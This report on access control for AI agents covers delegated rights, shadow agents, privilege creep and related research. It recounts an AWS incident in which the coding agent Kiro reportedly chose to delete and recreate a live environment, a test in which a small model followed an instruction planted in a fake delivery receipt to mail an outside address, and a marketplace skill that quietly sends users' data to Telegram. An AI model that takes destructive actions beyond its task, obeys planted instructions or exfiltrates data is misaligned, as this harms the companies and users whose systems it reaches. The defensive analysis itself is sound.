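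South describes a draft extension that would treat an agent as a separate kind of entry, with its own attributes, group memberships and owners. An IT department could then create an agent's accounts across many applications at once, and delete them the same way. Revoking a token ends the agent's current access, but the agent may keep its registration and its place on other systems' access lists, and could use them again. Deleting the identity should remove all of these, provided every connected application receives the deletion message and acts on it.

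The draft gives companies a place to record an agent's owner, but it doesn't provide the event that starts the process. When an employee leaves, the company records the departure in its personnel system because it has to stop paying them. A purchasing agent has no salary, and its project can end without anyone updating a record that would trigger a SCIM request. Someone who knows what the agent was for has to report that its work is finished.

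### What each route lets the agent do

The differences between the routes are easier to compare as sets of rights. Call the user's rights U, the scope the user consented to C, and the rights that company policy lets agents use P. Under delegated access:

effective access = U ∩ C ∩ P

The symbol ∩ means "in both", so the agent has a right only if all three sets contain it. Surapani and colleagues explain that the user's rights and the company's policy both have to count because a user may ask for something that policy prohibits, and the company may offer a tool that the user has no right to use.

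When the agent has its own identity, only one set matters, the rights A that someone assigned to it:

effective access = A

In a shared account, let N₁, N₂ and so on be the rights that each program using the account needs. Over time:

effective access → N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

The symbol ∪ means "in any". The arrow is there because an account seldom starts with all these rights. Its administrator adds a right whenever a program fails without it, and every other program on the account gets that right too.

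For example, a purchasing agent could be given up to six rights. The procurement manager has all of them except the right to change suppliers' bank details. When the agent asks for consent, the manager allows it to read stock levels, read contracts, submit orders and approve payments. Company policy forbids agents to approve payments or change bank details. If the agent has its own identity, the IAM team gives it the rights to read stock levels, read contracts and submit orders. If it uses a shared account, the other programs on that account archive contracts, run payments and maintain supplier records.

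| Right | Logged in as the manager | Delegated by the manager | Own identity | Shared account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit contracts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Approve payments | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Change bank details | No | No | No | Yes |

An agent logged in as the manager has U, all five of the manager's rights. On the shared account it has all six, though no program there needs more than three. Delegation and a separate identity both give the agent the three rights it needs, but for different reasons, which matters when somebody makes a mistake. Under delegation, the manager consented to payment approval, but company policy removed it. If an engineer had assigned payment approval to the agent's own identity, nothing in the formula would have removed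 it. Under delegation, the manager who consents, the team that writes the policy and whoever approved the manager's rights can each narrow the agent's access independently.

With delegation, what an agent can do also depends on who is asking. A clerk who can read stock levels and contracts but not submit orders could delegate only the two reading rights. An agent with its own identity could place an order for the clerk, unless it separately checks what the clerk may do. Delegation is less practical for an agent that reorders paper at three in the morning, because it may have no user to act for. Someone then has to assign it rights of its own or let a user's consent last overnight.

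Under a workload identity, the purchasing agent has whatever rights someone assigned to its application, provided it is the only agent in that application. If the application contains several agents, its role tends to accumulate rights as a shared account does.

Some agents mix the two arrangements, like the one that reconciles invoices overnight and answers an accountant's questions in the morning. The credential the agent sends with each request determines which rights apply, so the developers should make the software choose the credential according to who started the task. If the model can choose freely, the agent's effective access is A ∪ (U ∩ C ∩ P), and an accountant could benefit from rights the company meant only for the overnight job.

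The formulas also leave out quantity. An agent with the right to submit orders can order one box of paper or ten thousand, so the company also needs a spending limit and someone responsible for it.

### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was involved. Amazon disputes much of the report.

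The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a newspaper report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving a different Amazon coding tool.

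Amazon attributes the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that a misconfigured role caused the problem, which could also have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

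The two accounts differ more about blame than about access. In both, an engineer had more rights than they should have had. According to the newspaper, the agent received those rights along with the task, and Amazon's statement doesn't contradict this. In the notation above, the agent had U, and U was larger than people at Amazon thought. Amazon is right that such a role would have been dangerous no matter who used it, but the public facts don't establish whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment.

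A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If that describes the December case, and Kiro does ask for approval by default, then someone had either turned off those requests or approved the action. Either way, the engineer doing the work decided to let Kiro proceed. Even with the misconfigured role, a company policy barring agents from deleting production systems would have stopped the deletion if the agent had been using delegated access and the system had enforced the policy.

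Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use. A second reviewer is a sensible remedy for an engineer with too many rights, whether or not AI is involved, so the change is weak evidence for either account, though The Decoder thinks it is in tension with the claim of user error. Under the new rule, a colleague takes over part of the approval from the engineer who wants the access. It is not clear from either account who originally granted the role or who was supposed to check it.

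### What NIST is asking

NIST's February 2026 concept paper covers many of the same problems, mostly as questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation when an agent acts for someone, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to a person's when that person has to approve something. They ask how to keep tamper-proof logs of an agent's actions and intent, how to trace each action back to a human authorisation, and whether policies can change automatically when an agent gets new tools. They also ask how a company would determine when an agent has combined individually harmless documents into an answer the user has no right to see.

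The proposed project would cover agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper suggests everyday office work, security analysis, and software development as possible settings. The project would produce a practice guide based on working examples that NIST would build in its laboratories with commercial products.

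Comments on the paper closed on 2 April. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the paper's "AI" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. By mid-November 2026 the centre had published a summary of the responses on an online resource hub but had not yet issued a draft project description. Two blog posts have also come out, the August one on poor practices and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The announcement of Galluzzo's talk on the project, scheduled for 10 November, still called the demonstration "planned".

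The concept paper repeatedly asks how to connect an agent to a human, but not which human. A technical standard could equally well log the engineer who launched the agent, the manager who consented or the owner of the finance system as that person.

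## Agents set up without approval

An employee can connect an AI agent to company systems without telling the security, IAM or AI teams. An agent that those teams don't know about or haven't approved is called a *shadow agent*. The term comes from *shadow IT*, the software, hardware and online services that employees adopt without the IT department's approval, such as a file-sharing site where a sales team keeps its customer list.

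Researchers studied shadow IT long before companies had AI agents. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 papers published between 2000 and 2018.

### Why employees avoid the IT department

The most common explanations in the papers are that official systems don't do what employees need and that IT departments don't understand the business. Each appears in 41% of the papers. Slow responses from IT and the growing ease of setting up technology without help each appear in 21%. A department can rent a cloud service for little money upfront, while the official process may require extensive documentation even for a small pilot.

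These are percentages of papers rather than employees, so they show what researchers wrote about, which may not be what causes most shadow IT. Much of the research consists of interviews and case studies. Only 16 of the 107 papers had a purely quantitative design, and 22 were not empirical. The review's source for its claim that 80% of employees use unapproved software is an article on a trade website.

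Klotz and colleagues summarise a study in which Haag and colleagues compared people who used unofficial systems with people who didn't. Both groups found the mandatory system equally useful, and Haag and colleagues concluded that improving it probably wouldn't stop people from using unofficial ones. The finding is some evidence against the theory that unmet needs drive shadow IT, because people whose needs weren't met should have found the mandatory system less useful.

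Khalil and colleagues interviewed ten IT managers and ten business managers about cloud services. All ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four business managers did. Business managers mentioned benefits 19 times and threats 6 times, while IT managers mentioned benefits 9 times and threats 25 times. These twenty interviews suggest that whether a new tool gets approval depends partly on who is asked, though they can't show which group judges the risks better.

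Some employees bypass approval without knowing it. Dittes and colleagues found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Four of the nine organisations that Silic and Back studied had no policy on shadow IT.

Shadow IT has benefits, though few studies have measured them well. Klotz and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better with software they built themselves. In one case, employees built a web platform that helped sales representatives and engineers with construction drawings, order scheduling and price calculations. But expected savings materialised in only a few cases. The harms include security risks, duplicate systems that raise costs, and data that differ from official records. A tool may also depend on the one employee who built it, often without documentation.

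### Business-managed IT

Business units also run some technology openly. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) separates hidden systems from those that a business unit manages with the IT department's knowledge. The same software can fall into either category. A sales team's customer database is shadow IT while the IT department doesn't know about it, and can become *business-managed IT* once the team and the IT department agree who looks after it.

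At that point, according to Klotz and colleagues, the company has to decide whether to keep the system and, if so, who will run it. It might shut the system down because the risk is too high, for instance. The IT department usually suits critical systems, and the business unit suits small ones or those that need specialist knowledge. They can also share the work, with IT supplying the platform and managing the risks while the business unit defines what the system should do.

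The review advises against banning shadow IT altogether, except in critical processes and highly regulated businesses, because a ban would sacrifice its benefits and discourage employees. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes a similar shift from eliminating shadow IT to managing it. It puts shadow IT adoption at 30–40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, with 75% projected by 2027.

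A procurement department could run its purchasing agent on the same terms. The department would tell IT what the agent is for, and the two would agree on who sets its access and who monitors it.

### What is different about an agent

Most of the causes of shadow IT also lead employees to set up agents without approval. An employee who can't get a useful report out of the finance system will look for another way to produce one, such as a spreadsheet or an agent.

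An unapproved agent can take actions, whereas an unapproved application mainly holds data. If a procurement manager copies supplier prices to an unapproved website, the prices may leak or go out of date. If the manager instead connects an agent just to compare prices, it may also be able to submit orders and edit contracts with the manager's rights. The company can shut down either one, but shutting down the agent won't cancel the orders it has already placed.

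Agents can also be harder to find than other shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues list several ways to discover shadow IT, including checking help desk requests, surveying employees and scanning computers for installed software. An agent that runs on its maker's servers may leave nothing on the employee's computer to scan, and if it uses the employee's login, its activity will look like the employee's in the logs. Surveys still work if employees answer honestly.

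The difference is one of degree, because ordinary cloud applications have long been able to act on users' accounts through OAuth consent.

### An unapproved AI tool at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, a web infrastructure company, disclosed a breach that began with an employee's AI tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an "AI Office Suite" made by a small company called Context.ai, and had granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this, which gave the suite broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, its email and file system.

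An attacker who had broken into Context.ai used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Workspace, took over an employee's account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Vercel told a "limited subset" of its customers to replace their credentials immediately.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, and neither company's account mentions anyone at Vercel assessing the tool. In effect, the employee both justified and approved the access. Whoever was responsible for Vercel's consent settings had made that possible, perhaps long before the tool existed.

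Context.ai and Vercel each have a reason to emphasise the other's part. Context.ai points to Vercel's settings. Vercel, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), says the compromise of the tool potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. The two accounts are compatible, since a theft from Context.ai could hurt Vercel only because someone at Vercel had given Context.ai access.

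The attacker used the tool's token directly, and nobody has reported that the AI itself did anything wrong. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told The Hacker News that the attack needed no new AI technique. Blasco compares it with earlier cases involving the software companies Salesloft and Gainsight, but thinks agent platforms make the problem worse because they hold many broad permissions and often belong to young companies with immature security.

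### When a setting gives the approval

Microsoft's documentation describes several ways for an agent to enter a company's *tenant*, the company's own area of Microsoft's login system. An employee can build an agent in a product such as Copilot Studio, which creates an identity for it. An employee can also add another company's agent by signing in to it and accepting a consent page.

Accepting that page adds a record of the outside agent to the tenant. The record automatically has the right to create up to 250 agent identities, and to change or delete the ones it creates. Administrators can't revoke this right on its own, so they have to disable or remove the whole record.

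One employee's consent can therefore let another company's software create agent identities in the employer's login system. An identity alone doesn't grant access to anything, and the software needs an administrator's permission before it can create user accounts for its agents, which reduces the risk. The audit log records every new agent identity, but only after it has been created, and someone has to check the log to notice it.

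The tenant's consent policy determines what access employees can grant to applications. Under the older default, described in Microsoft's guide to user consent, employees could give an application access to their own mailbox but not unrestricted access to every file in the company. Microsoft (2025) then tightened the default so that employees have to ask an administrator before a third-party application can access their files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended this requirement to email and Teams content from late October 2025. In June 2026 Microsoft added more permissions to the restricted list, including access to contacts and tasks.

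These changes apply to companies that use the consent policy Microsoft manages for them. They don't cancel consent that employees have already given, so an application that an employee allowed to read a mailbox in 2024 may still have that access.

A separate setting covers agents that employees create. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes an option named "Users can create agent blueprints". A blueprint is a template for agent identities. If the option is set to "Yes", anyone in the tenant can create one. Otherwise, it takes one of two special roles. (Microsoft does require every blueprint to have a sponsor.)

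With the option set to "Yes", an administrator has in effect approved every future blueprint, and the employee decides whether to create a particular agent. The owner of a system the agent will use may not hear about it until something goes wrong. Calling such an agent unauthorised seems a little unfair, since the employee may reasonably assume the company would have switched the option off if it objected.

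### How common unapproved agents are

For *AI Agents at Work 2026*, Okta paid the research firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Among the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and 24% did so regularly. Among the executives, 90% were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools.

The 52% includes chatbots and writing assistants, so the share who have used an unapproved agent is probably lower. The survey covered only workers who had used AI at work in the previous three months, so the figure is a share of AI users rather than of all employees. But workers who wrongly believed their tools were approved would have answered no, and there could be many of them if Dittes and colleagues are right that few rule-breakers know they are breaking rules.

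Okta presents the gap between executives and workers as executive overconfidence. That may be right, but the workers didn't necessarily work for the executives in the survey, and an executive can know about a tool that nobody approved. Security executives were less confident in a separate Okta survey, where fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were allowed to do. Security executives may know more about the problem, and the question was about agents rather than AI tools in general.

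Use of unapproved tools also varied by country, from 67% of workers in the United States to 31% in France. If the workers were spread across countries like the whole sample, only about 50 were French, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and the survey doesn't explain it.

In a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, only 14% said they sent agents to production with full security or IT approval. The other 86% could include people whose companies fully reviewed most of their agents, or partly reviewed all of them, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that 86% run agents nobody approved.

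The announcement of the research, Gravitee (2026), does not mention the 14% and gives a different sample, 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. It reports that 47% of the 3 million agents at large US and UK firms, or more than 1.5 million, are neither actively monitored nor secured. But 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million, so the total would have to be nearer 3.2 million. The 47% doesn't measure approval either, since a company can approve an agent and then never monitor it.

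Three-quarters of the 235 security leaders surveyed by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, an identity software company, had discovered unauthorised AI tools running with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring (Çıtak, 2026, *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*). In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about.

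These two figures count organisations, not agents. A company that searches thoroughly is also more likely to find unapproved agents, so a careful security team can look worse than a negligent one.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey drew 445 responses from IT and security professionals in late 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's summary. An agent without an owner may have been approved at some point, but nobody in particular would be responsible for checking whether that approval is still justified.

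### Blocking and fast registration

A company can stop employees from consenting to outside applications, so that an agent needs an administrator's approval. The Vercel breach is good evidence for doing this. When the employee tried to grant "Allow All", such a setting would have sent an administrator a request instead of issuing a token. The administrator might have approved it anyway, but could at least have asked why an office suite needed so much access.

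Blocking also works on employees who don't know the rules. Training may not be enough, since Klotz and colleagues report that greater awareness of the risks doesn't necessarily reduce shadow IT.

A consent block stops only connections that require consent. An employee can still copy documents into a personal account or let an agent work in a browser where the employee is already logged in. Çıtak cites a finding by the security company Netskope that 47% of people who use generative AI still do so through personal accounts. In Okta's survey, more than 20% of workers who used unapproved tools had given login details or passwords to an AI tool.

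An agent that logs in with an employee's password can be riskier than one that uses an OAuth token, because it may have all the employee's rights and the company has no consent record to find or cancel. If the company blocks OAuth tokens and employees give agents their passwords instead, the company could see fewer agents but face more risk. How many employees would do this is unknown.

A company can instead let employees register an agent by stating what it is for and who is responsible for it, and quickly give them limited access. Okta, which sells products for this, favours making the approved route the easiest one. Among workers who used unapproved tools, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said approved tools didn't meet their needs.

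Those answers give some support for faster approval, but even more workers said that using their own accounts was easier (80%) or that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). A shorter form might not change either reason. The survey also has no comparable answers from people who stuck to approved tools, and they might complain about slow approval just as much. When Haag and colleagues compared two such groups, dissatisfaction with the official system did not distinguish them.

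A better argument for registration is that a company can't review or revoke access it doesn't know about. The only measures Klotz and colleagues found for hidden systems were general ones such as policies, training and monitoring. Once the company knows about a system, it can assess the system, shut it down or assign someone to run it.

Registration does little good if every request is approved automatically, because the company would then have a complete list of agents with too much access. A stated purpose doesn't limit an agent unless some control enforces it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, only 11% of respondents said they automatically block actions that exceed an agent's scope, while another 38% said they require human approval and 24% said they require a log entry.

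None of these studies compares companies that block agents with companies that register them quickly. A company can also do both, blocking some rights and granting others quickly. One of Microsoft's built-in policies lets employees consent only to applications from verified publishers or ones registered in the company's tenant, and only for permissions the company has classed as low-impact. Employees can ask an administrator for anything else, if the company has turned on the request process. A purchasing agent could then start reading stock levels the same day, while someone considers whether it may approve payments.

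Someone still has to decide which permissions are low-impact. An administrator might include permission to read supplier records, but the owner of the finance system would know that those records include bank details.

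## How unused and ownerless permissions build up

Permissions also pile up at companies where someone approved every one of them, because a permission that was sensible when approved can still work years after the need for it has gone. This buildup is called *privilege creep*. It is hardest to stop on an *orphaned account*, which still works but has nobody currently responsible for it, so nobody is left to notice that the need has ended. Companies had orphaned accounts long before they had AI agents, especially among their service accounts.

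### The life of a service account

Suppose a developer needs a program to copy new supplier records into the finance system every night. The developer creates a service account for it with a few narrow rights, but the first two runs fail, each because a different right is missing. The deadline is close, so the developer gives the account an administrator's role, and the program works. The program also has to log in unattended, so the developer pastes the account's secret into the code. Some months later, a colleague who needs something similar copies the code, including the secret.

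Then the developer moves to another team, and the company starts importing supplier records in a different way. An IAM analyst who comes across the account can see its rights and perhaps its last login, but not which programs contain its secret. Deleting the account might change nothing, or it might stop supplier payments at the end of the quarter. The analyst would get the blame for stopped payments but very little credit for tidying the account list. So the analyst leaves the account alone, and the next person to find it will probably do the same.

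Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* describes this trap in general terms, saying that a hard-coded workload identity is hard to clean up without "unintended consequences". Of the code repositories that Microsoft analysed in 2023, 23% contained exposed secrets such as passwords and API keys. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found service accounts with overly permissive Owner or Editor roles in more than 60% of Google Cloud projects. Either role lets an account edit or delete resources the business depends on.

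Unlike an employee's account, a service account has no personnel record to show when it should be closed, and Microsoft notes that workload identities can gradually fall out of use. Personnel records eventually lead to most employees' accounts being closed, but they don't keep permissions up to date when someone changes jobs within the organisation. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* reports a survey of cybersecurity decision-makers in which 96% said people at their organisations had access far beyond what their roles required. One respondent said elevated permissions "often remain unchanged" after someone's role changes, and another complained about former employees who still had access.

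Service accounts may also escape the extra attention powerful employees get. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 39% of respondents defined a "privileged identity" as only IT administrators or their equivalents, and another 45% chose answers about other people, such as developers. The definition chosen by 15% covers any machine identity with access to sensitive data. At the other companies, the nightly import account might have an administrator's role without being on anyone's list of privileged accounts.

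Senior leaders seem to think the problem is smaller than their staff do. CIO Influence reports that in a survey by ManageEngine, which sells identity software, 80% of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts, but barely half of practitioners confirmed it. Only 12% of organisations had fully automated the life cycle of machine identities. The survey covered 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*.

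Palo Alto Networks found a similar gap but made it look wider than it is. It compares the 54% of top executives who think their organisation is completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege with the 61% of practitioners who disagree. At most 39% of practitioners agree, so the gap is at least 15 points. Only 1.4% of the whole sample, about 41 people, worked below management level, so the "practitioners" are either a very small group or mostly managers themselves.

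### Permissions that nobody uses

Identities use only a small share of the permissions they have, according to measurements by two companies that sell tools for dealing with the problem. The best-known figure, 1%, comes from Microsoft's 2023 report, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments of companies' cloud systems. A year later, Microsoft put the share at 2% for all identities and 3% for workload identities, using data from 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. The security company Permiso found a share of 5.3% across users and roles in 2022, as Dark Reading reports.

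The 1% figure mainly reflects the habit of granting ready-made roles that include every permission. The big cloud platforms had more than 40,000 separate permissions between them, and Microsoft found that over half of identities could use every permission on every resource. An identity with 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 different ones to reach 1%, which hardly any job requires. An account with such a role also gains permissions when the cloud provider launches a new service, without anyone at the company deciding to grant them.

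Some unused rights are necessary. A program that restores backups, for example, should have rights it almost never uses. Microsoft calls an identity inactive if it has used none of its permissions for 90 days, so a program that runs once a year to close the company's books would look inactive for about nine months of the year. An IAM team can use usage data to decide which rights to ask about, but someone who knows what the account is for still has to answer, and an orphaned account has no such person.

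Some companies seem to remove inactive accounts. In Microsoft's figures, the share of workload identities that were inactive fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. Microsoft credits its own product, though a change in which customers it measured could also have contributed. The share of permissions that workload identities used showed no similar improvement, at "less than 5%" in one report and 3% in the next. If both trends are real, companies find it easier to remove an unused account than to cut excess permissions from one in use.

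### A default that nobody chose

The other much-quoted measurement concerns workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service. A workflow is a file that defines automated jobs, such as testing new code whenever someone submits it, and GitHub gives each job a temporary token for the repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it.

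Koishybayev and colleagues looked in each workflow file for the field that sets the token's permissions and found it in only about 900. The remaining files left GitHub's default in place, which at the time allowed writing. The researchers counted write access as excessive because they argue that this kind of automation should almost never change code, but they did not work out what each workflow needed. Their method of collecting data favoured repositories whose workflows modify the repository or call GitHub's API, and some of those workflows must have needed write access. A repository's settings could also have restricted the token without this showing in the workflow file. The study does establish that almost no developers had set these permissions in their workflow files, which is more useful for the question of ownership than whether the access was excessive. GitHub had configured the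 access, and for most workflows there is no sign that anyone justified or approved it.

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for workflows in new organisations but left existing organisations as they were. That June, GitHub acknowledged that a "significant number" of workflows still had write access they didn't need because of the old default. Microsoft's tighter consent settings also left earlier consent in force. Changing a default in this way affects only future grants, so someone else has to review the old ones, and that may not be anybody's job.

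A newer study, *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from the most popular repositories and found 46.3% over-privileged. The drop from the earlier 99.8% isn't evidence of progress, because the samples and definitions differ. *Granite* addresses the problem that every step in a job shares the whole job's permissions. In one example, a job fetches the code, lists the files that a proposed change affects, and posts comments on the proposal. Only the last step needs to write to the proposal, but all three can. In March 2025 an attacker compromised the widely used component that lists changed files and made it print secrets into the workflows' logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories.

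Programs that share a service account get each other's rights in much the same way. The GitHub token can be too broad, but it stops working when the job ends, while a service account's secret keeps working for years.

### How many machine identities there are

Palo Alto Networks puts the current ratio at 109 machine identities for every human one, up from 82 a year earlier. Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,930 decision-makers for it in March and April 2026, and the ratio is probably not very accurate because it relies on what respondents reported about their own organisations. AI agents make up 79 of the 109, which leaves 30 other machine identities. Unless last year's 82 already included at least 52 agents, the number of other machine identities per person has fallen, or people have started to call some of them agents.

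The figure of 79 agents per person is also hard to reconcile with Gravitee's estimate that large US and UK firms have 3 million agents in total. At that rate, 3 million agents would cover only about 38,000 people, the staff of one large company.

Microsoft counted the identities in its customers' clouds rather than surveying the customers, and found 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones in 2023. That is about five to one, although the same report gives the ratio as ten to one, which might be an average across companies. The gap between five to one and Palo Alto Networks' 109 to one is partly due to different definitions. Microsoft counts software such as applications and containers, while Palo Alto Networks also counts secrets, certificates and tokens, so it could count a single program several times.

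None of these ratios shows how many identities lack an owner. One engineer can reasonably be responsible for a thousand identical, short-lived identities created from one template, but can lose track of five service accounts that each do something different.

### Measuring creep in an agent's task

People have more reason to grant broad rights to an agent than to the nightly import program, because the agent's next task may be different. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can reach.

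The alternative is to start small and add rights as tasks require them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, show why that isn't enough by measuring which rights an agent could use at every step of a task, whether or not it uses them. Let Hₜ be the rights the agent has at step t, and Nₜ the rights that step t needs. The paper's main measures are:

- *Capability-step exposure*: the number of rights in Hₜ but not in Nₜ, added up over all the steps. One unneeded right at one step counts as one unit.
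- *Stale-after-use exposure*: the part of that total made up of rights that an earlier step needed and that neither the current step nor any later one does. This is the direct measure of privilege creep.
- *Residual privilege debt*: the number of rights the agent still has after the last step.

For example, when the usual supplier has run out, the purchasing agent that reorders printer paper reads the stock level, searches a catalogue for another supplier, opens the contracts folder to compare terms, emails a sales representative and submits an order. Each of the five steps needs a single, different permission.

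| How the agent gets its rights | Unneeded rights at each step | Capability-step exposure | Stale-after-use exposure | Residual privilege debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five fixed at the start | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Added on demand and kept | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Leased for one step at a time | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared account with three further rights | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 10 | 8 |

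With all five rights fixed at the start, at every step the agent has four it doesn't need. Some are needed only at later steps, such as the right to submit orders while the agent is still reading stock levels. The others are left over from earlier steps. The agent has one leftover right at the second step, when it no longer needs to read stock levels, two at the third, and so on. Adding these counts across the five steps gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

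Adding rights on demand removes the waiting rights and so halves the exposure, but the ten units of leftover rights remain. An approver could refuse every unjustified request and still end up with as much privilege creep as someone who granted the whole list on the first morning. Better approval can't fix this, because leftover rights build up when no one revokes them. At many companies, revoking rights is the job of a different team or of no team at all.

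The task never needs the shared account's three further rights (editing contracts, approving payments and changing bank details), so over five steps they add 15 units of exposure. They don't add to the stale rights. In this example, the account's breadth adds more exposure than the leftover rights do, so anyone concerned with overall exposure should look at breadth first.

### What the CreepScope experiments found

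Yu and colleagues applied these measures to 12 workflows, four each for storage, communication and cloud operations. A program replayed the same requests under each arrangement for granting rights, with no AI model involved. Mean capability-step exposure was 26 with rights fixed at the start, 13 with rights added on demand and 0 with rights leased for each step. The mean rose to about 117 when the agent had every right in the domain, including ones the workflow never needed. Stale-after-use exposure was 13 in every arrangement except leasing, where it was 0.

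The averages follow from the design. If a workflow has n steps and each needs its own right, fixing the rights at the start gives an exposure of n(n − 1), and adding them on demand gives half of that. The 12 workflows had four to seven steps. If there were equally many of each length, the mean exposure with rights fixed at the start would be (12 + 20 + 30 + 42) ÷ 4 = 26, which is the reported figure. The replay is therefore more a check that the software counts correctly than a finding about agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the zero for leasing is true "by construction".

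A smaller experiment tested Qwen2 7B, a small language model running on a local machine. In a simulated mail system, the model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 of those runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where that permission had expired after the legitimate message. It finished the real task every time.

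This illustrates well why a leftover right matters, since the right to send had been proper a moment earlier. But the experiment covered only one model, one workflow and one attack. Each arrangement had three adversarial runs, which differed only in their random seed and had the same outcome.

A controlled replay can't show how much unneeded access companies' agents have, because its workflows are invented. It also assumes perfect knowledge of which right each step needs. A real company would have to get that knowledge from a person or from software that sometimes guesses wrong, and a wrong guess would stop the agent mid-task. The workflows have no repeated steps, retries or choices between routes, which make it harder to tell when a right has been used for the last time. For example, a lease that expired after the purchasing agent's first email would cause trouble if the sales representative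 replied with a question.

Residual privilege debt also leaves out time. The five steps of the paper order might take a minute, while the five rights left at the end could last until somebody removes them, but the measure counts those rights once, however long they last. They would also still be there when the agent begins its next task, so an agent that gains rights with each new kind of job could look reasonable in each task and still accumulate a great many over a year. Data from real companies is needed to show whether that happens often and whether more exposure leads to more harm.

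### Skills that do more than the user asked

People also extend agents by installing *skills*, packages of written instructions and sometimes code that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. They found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of these, or 9.6%.

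One definition of over-privilege depends on what the user asks for. An action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it, or if the agent can complete the task without it. For example, a user of a skill that tracks focused work might ask for a graph of the past seven days. The skill also tells the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them, with the report, to an outside recipient on Telegram. Sending a report elsewhere would be fine if the user had asked for it.

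To find such actions, software first compared each skill's instructions and code with its stated purpose and flagged 8,328 skills as suspect. It then generated plausible user requests, ran each suspect skill with and without the questionable action, and used a language model to judge whether the task still succeeded. Manual checks of 300 positive results suggest that about 94% of the positives were correct. Those checks don't measure what the software missed, but in a separate test on 200 hand-labelled skills, it caught 95 of the 100 bad ones.

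The 9.6% figure describes skills offered in marketplaces. Companies may install mostly popular skills from publishers they know, or they may not look very carefully, and the study doesn't show which. CreepScope counts rights an agent could use, while SkillScope counts actions a skill leads the agent to take with rights the agent already has. Broad leftover rights make such a skill more dangerous.

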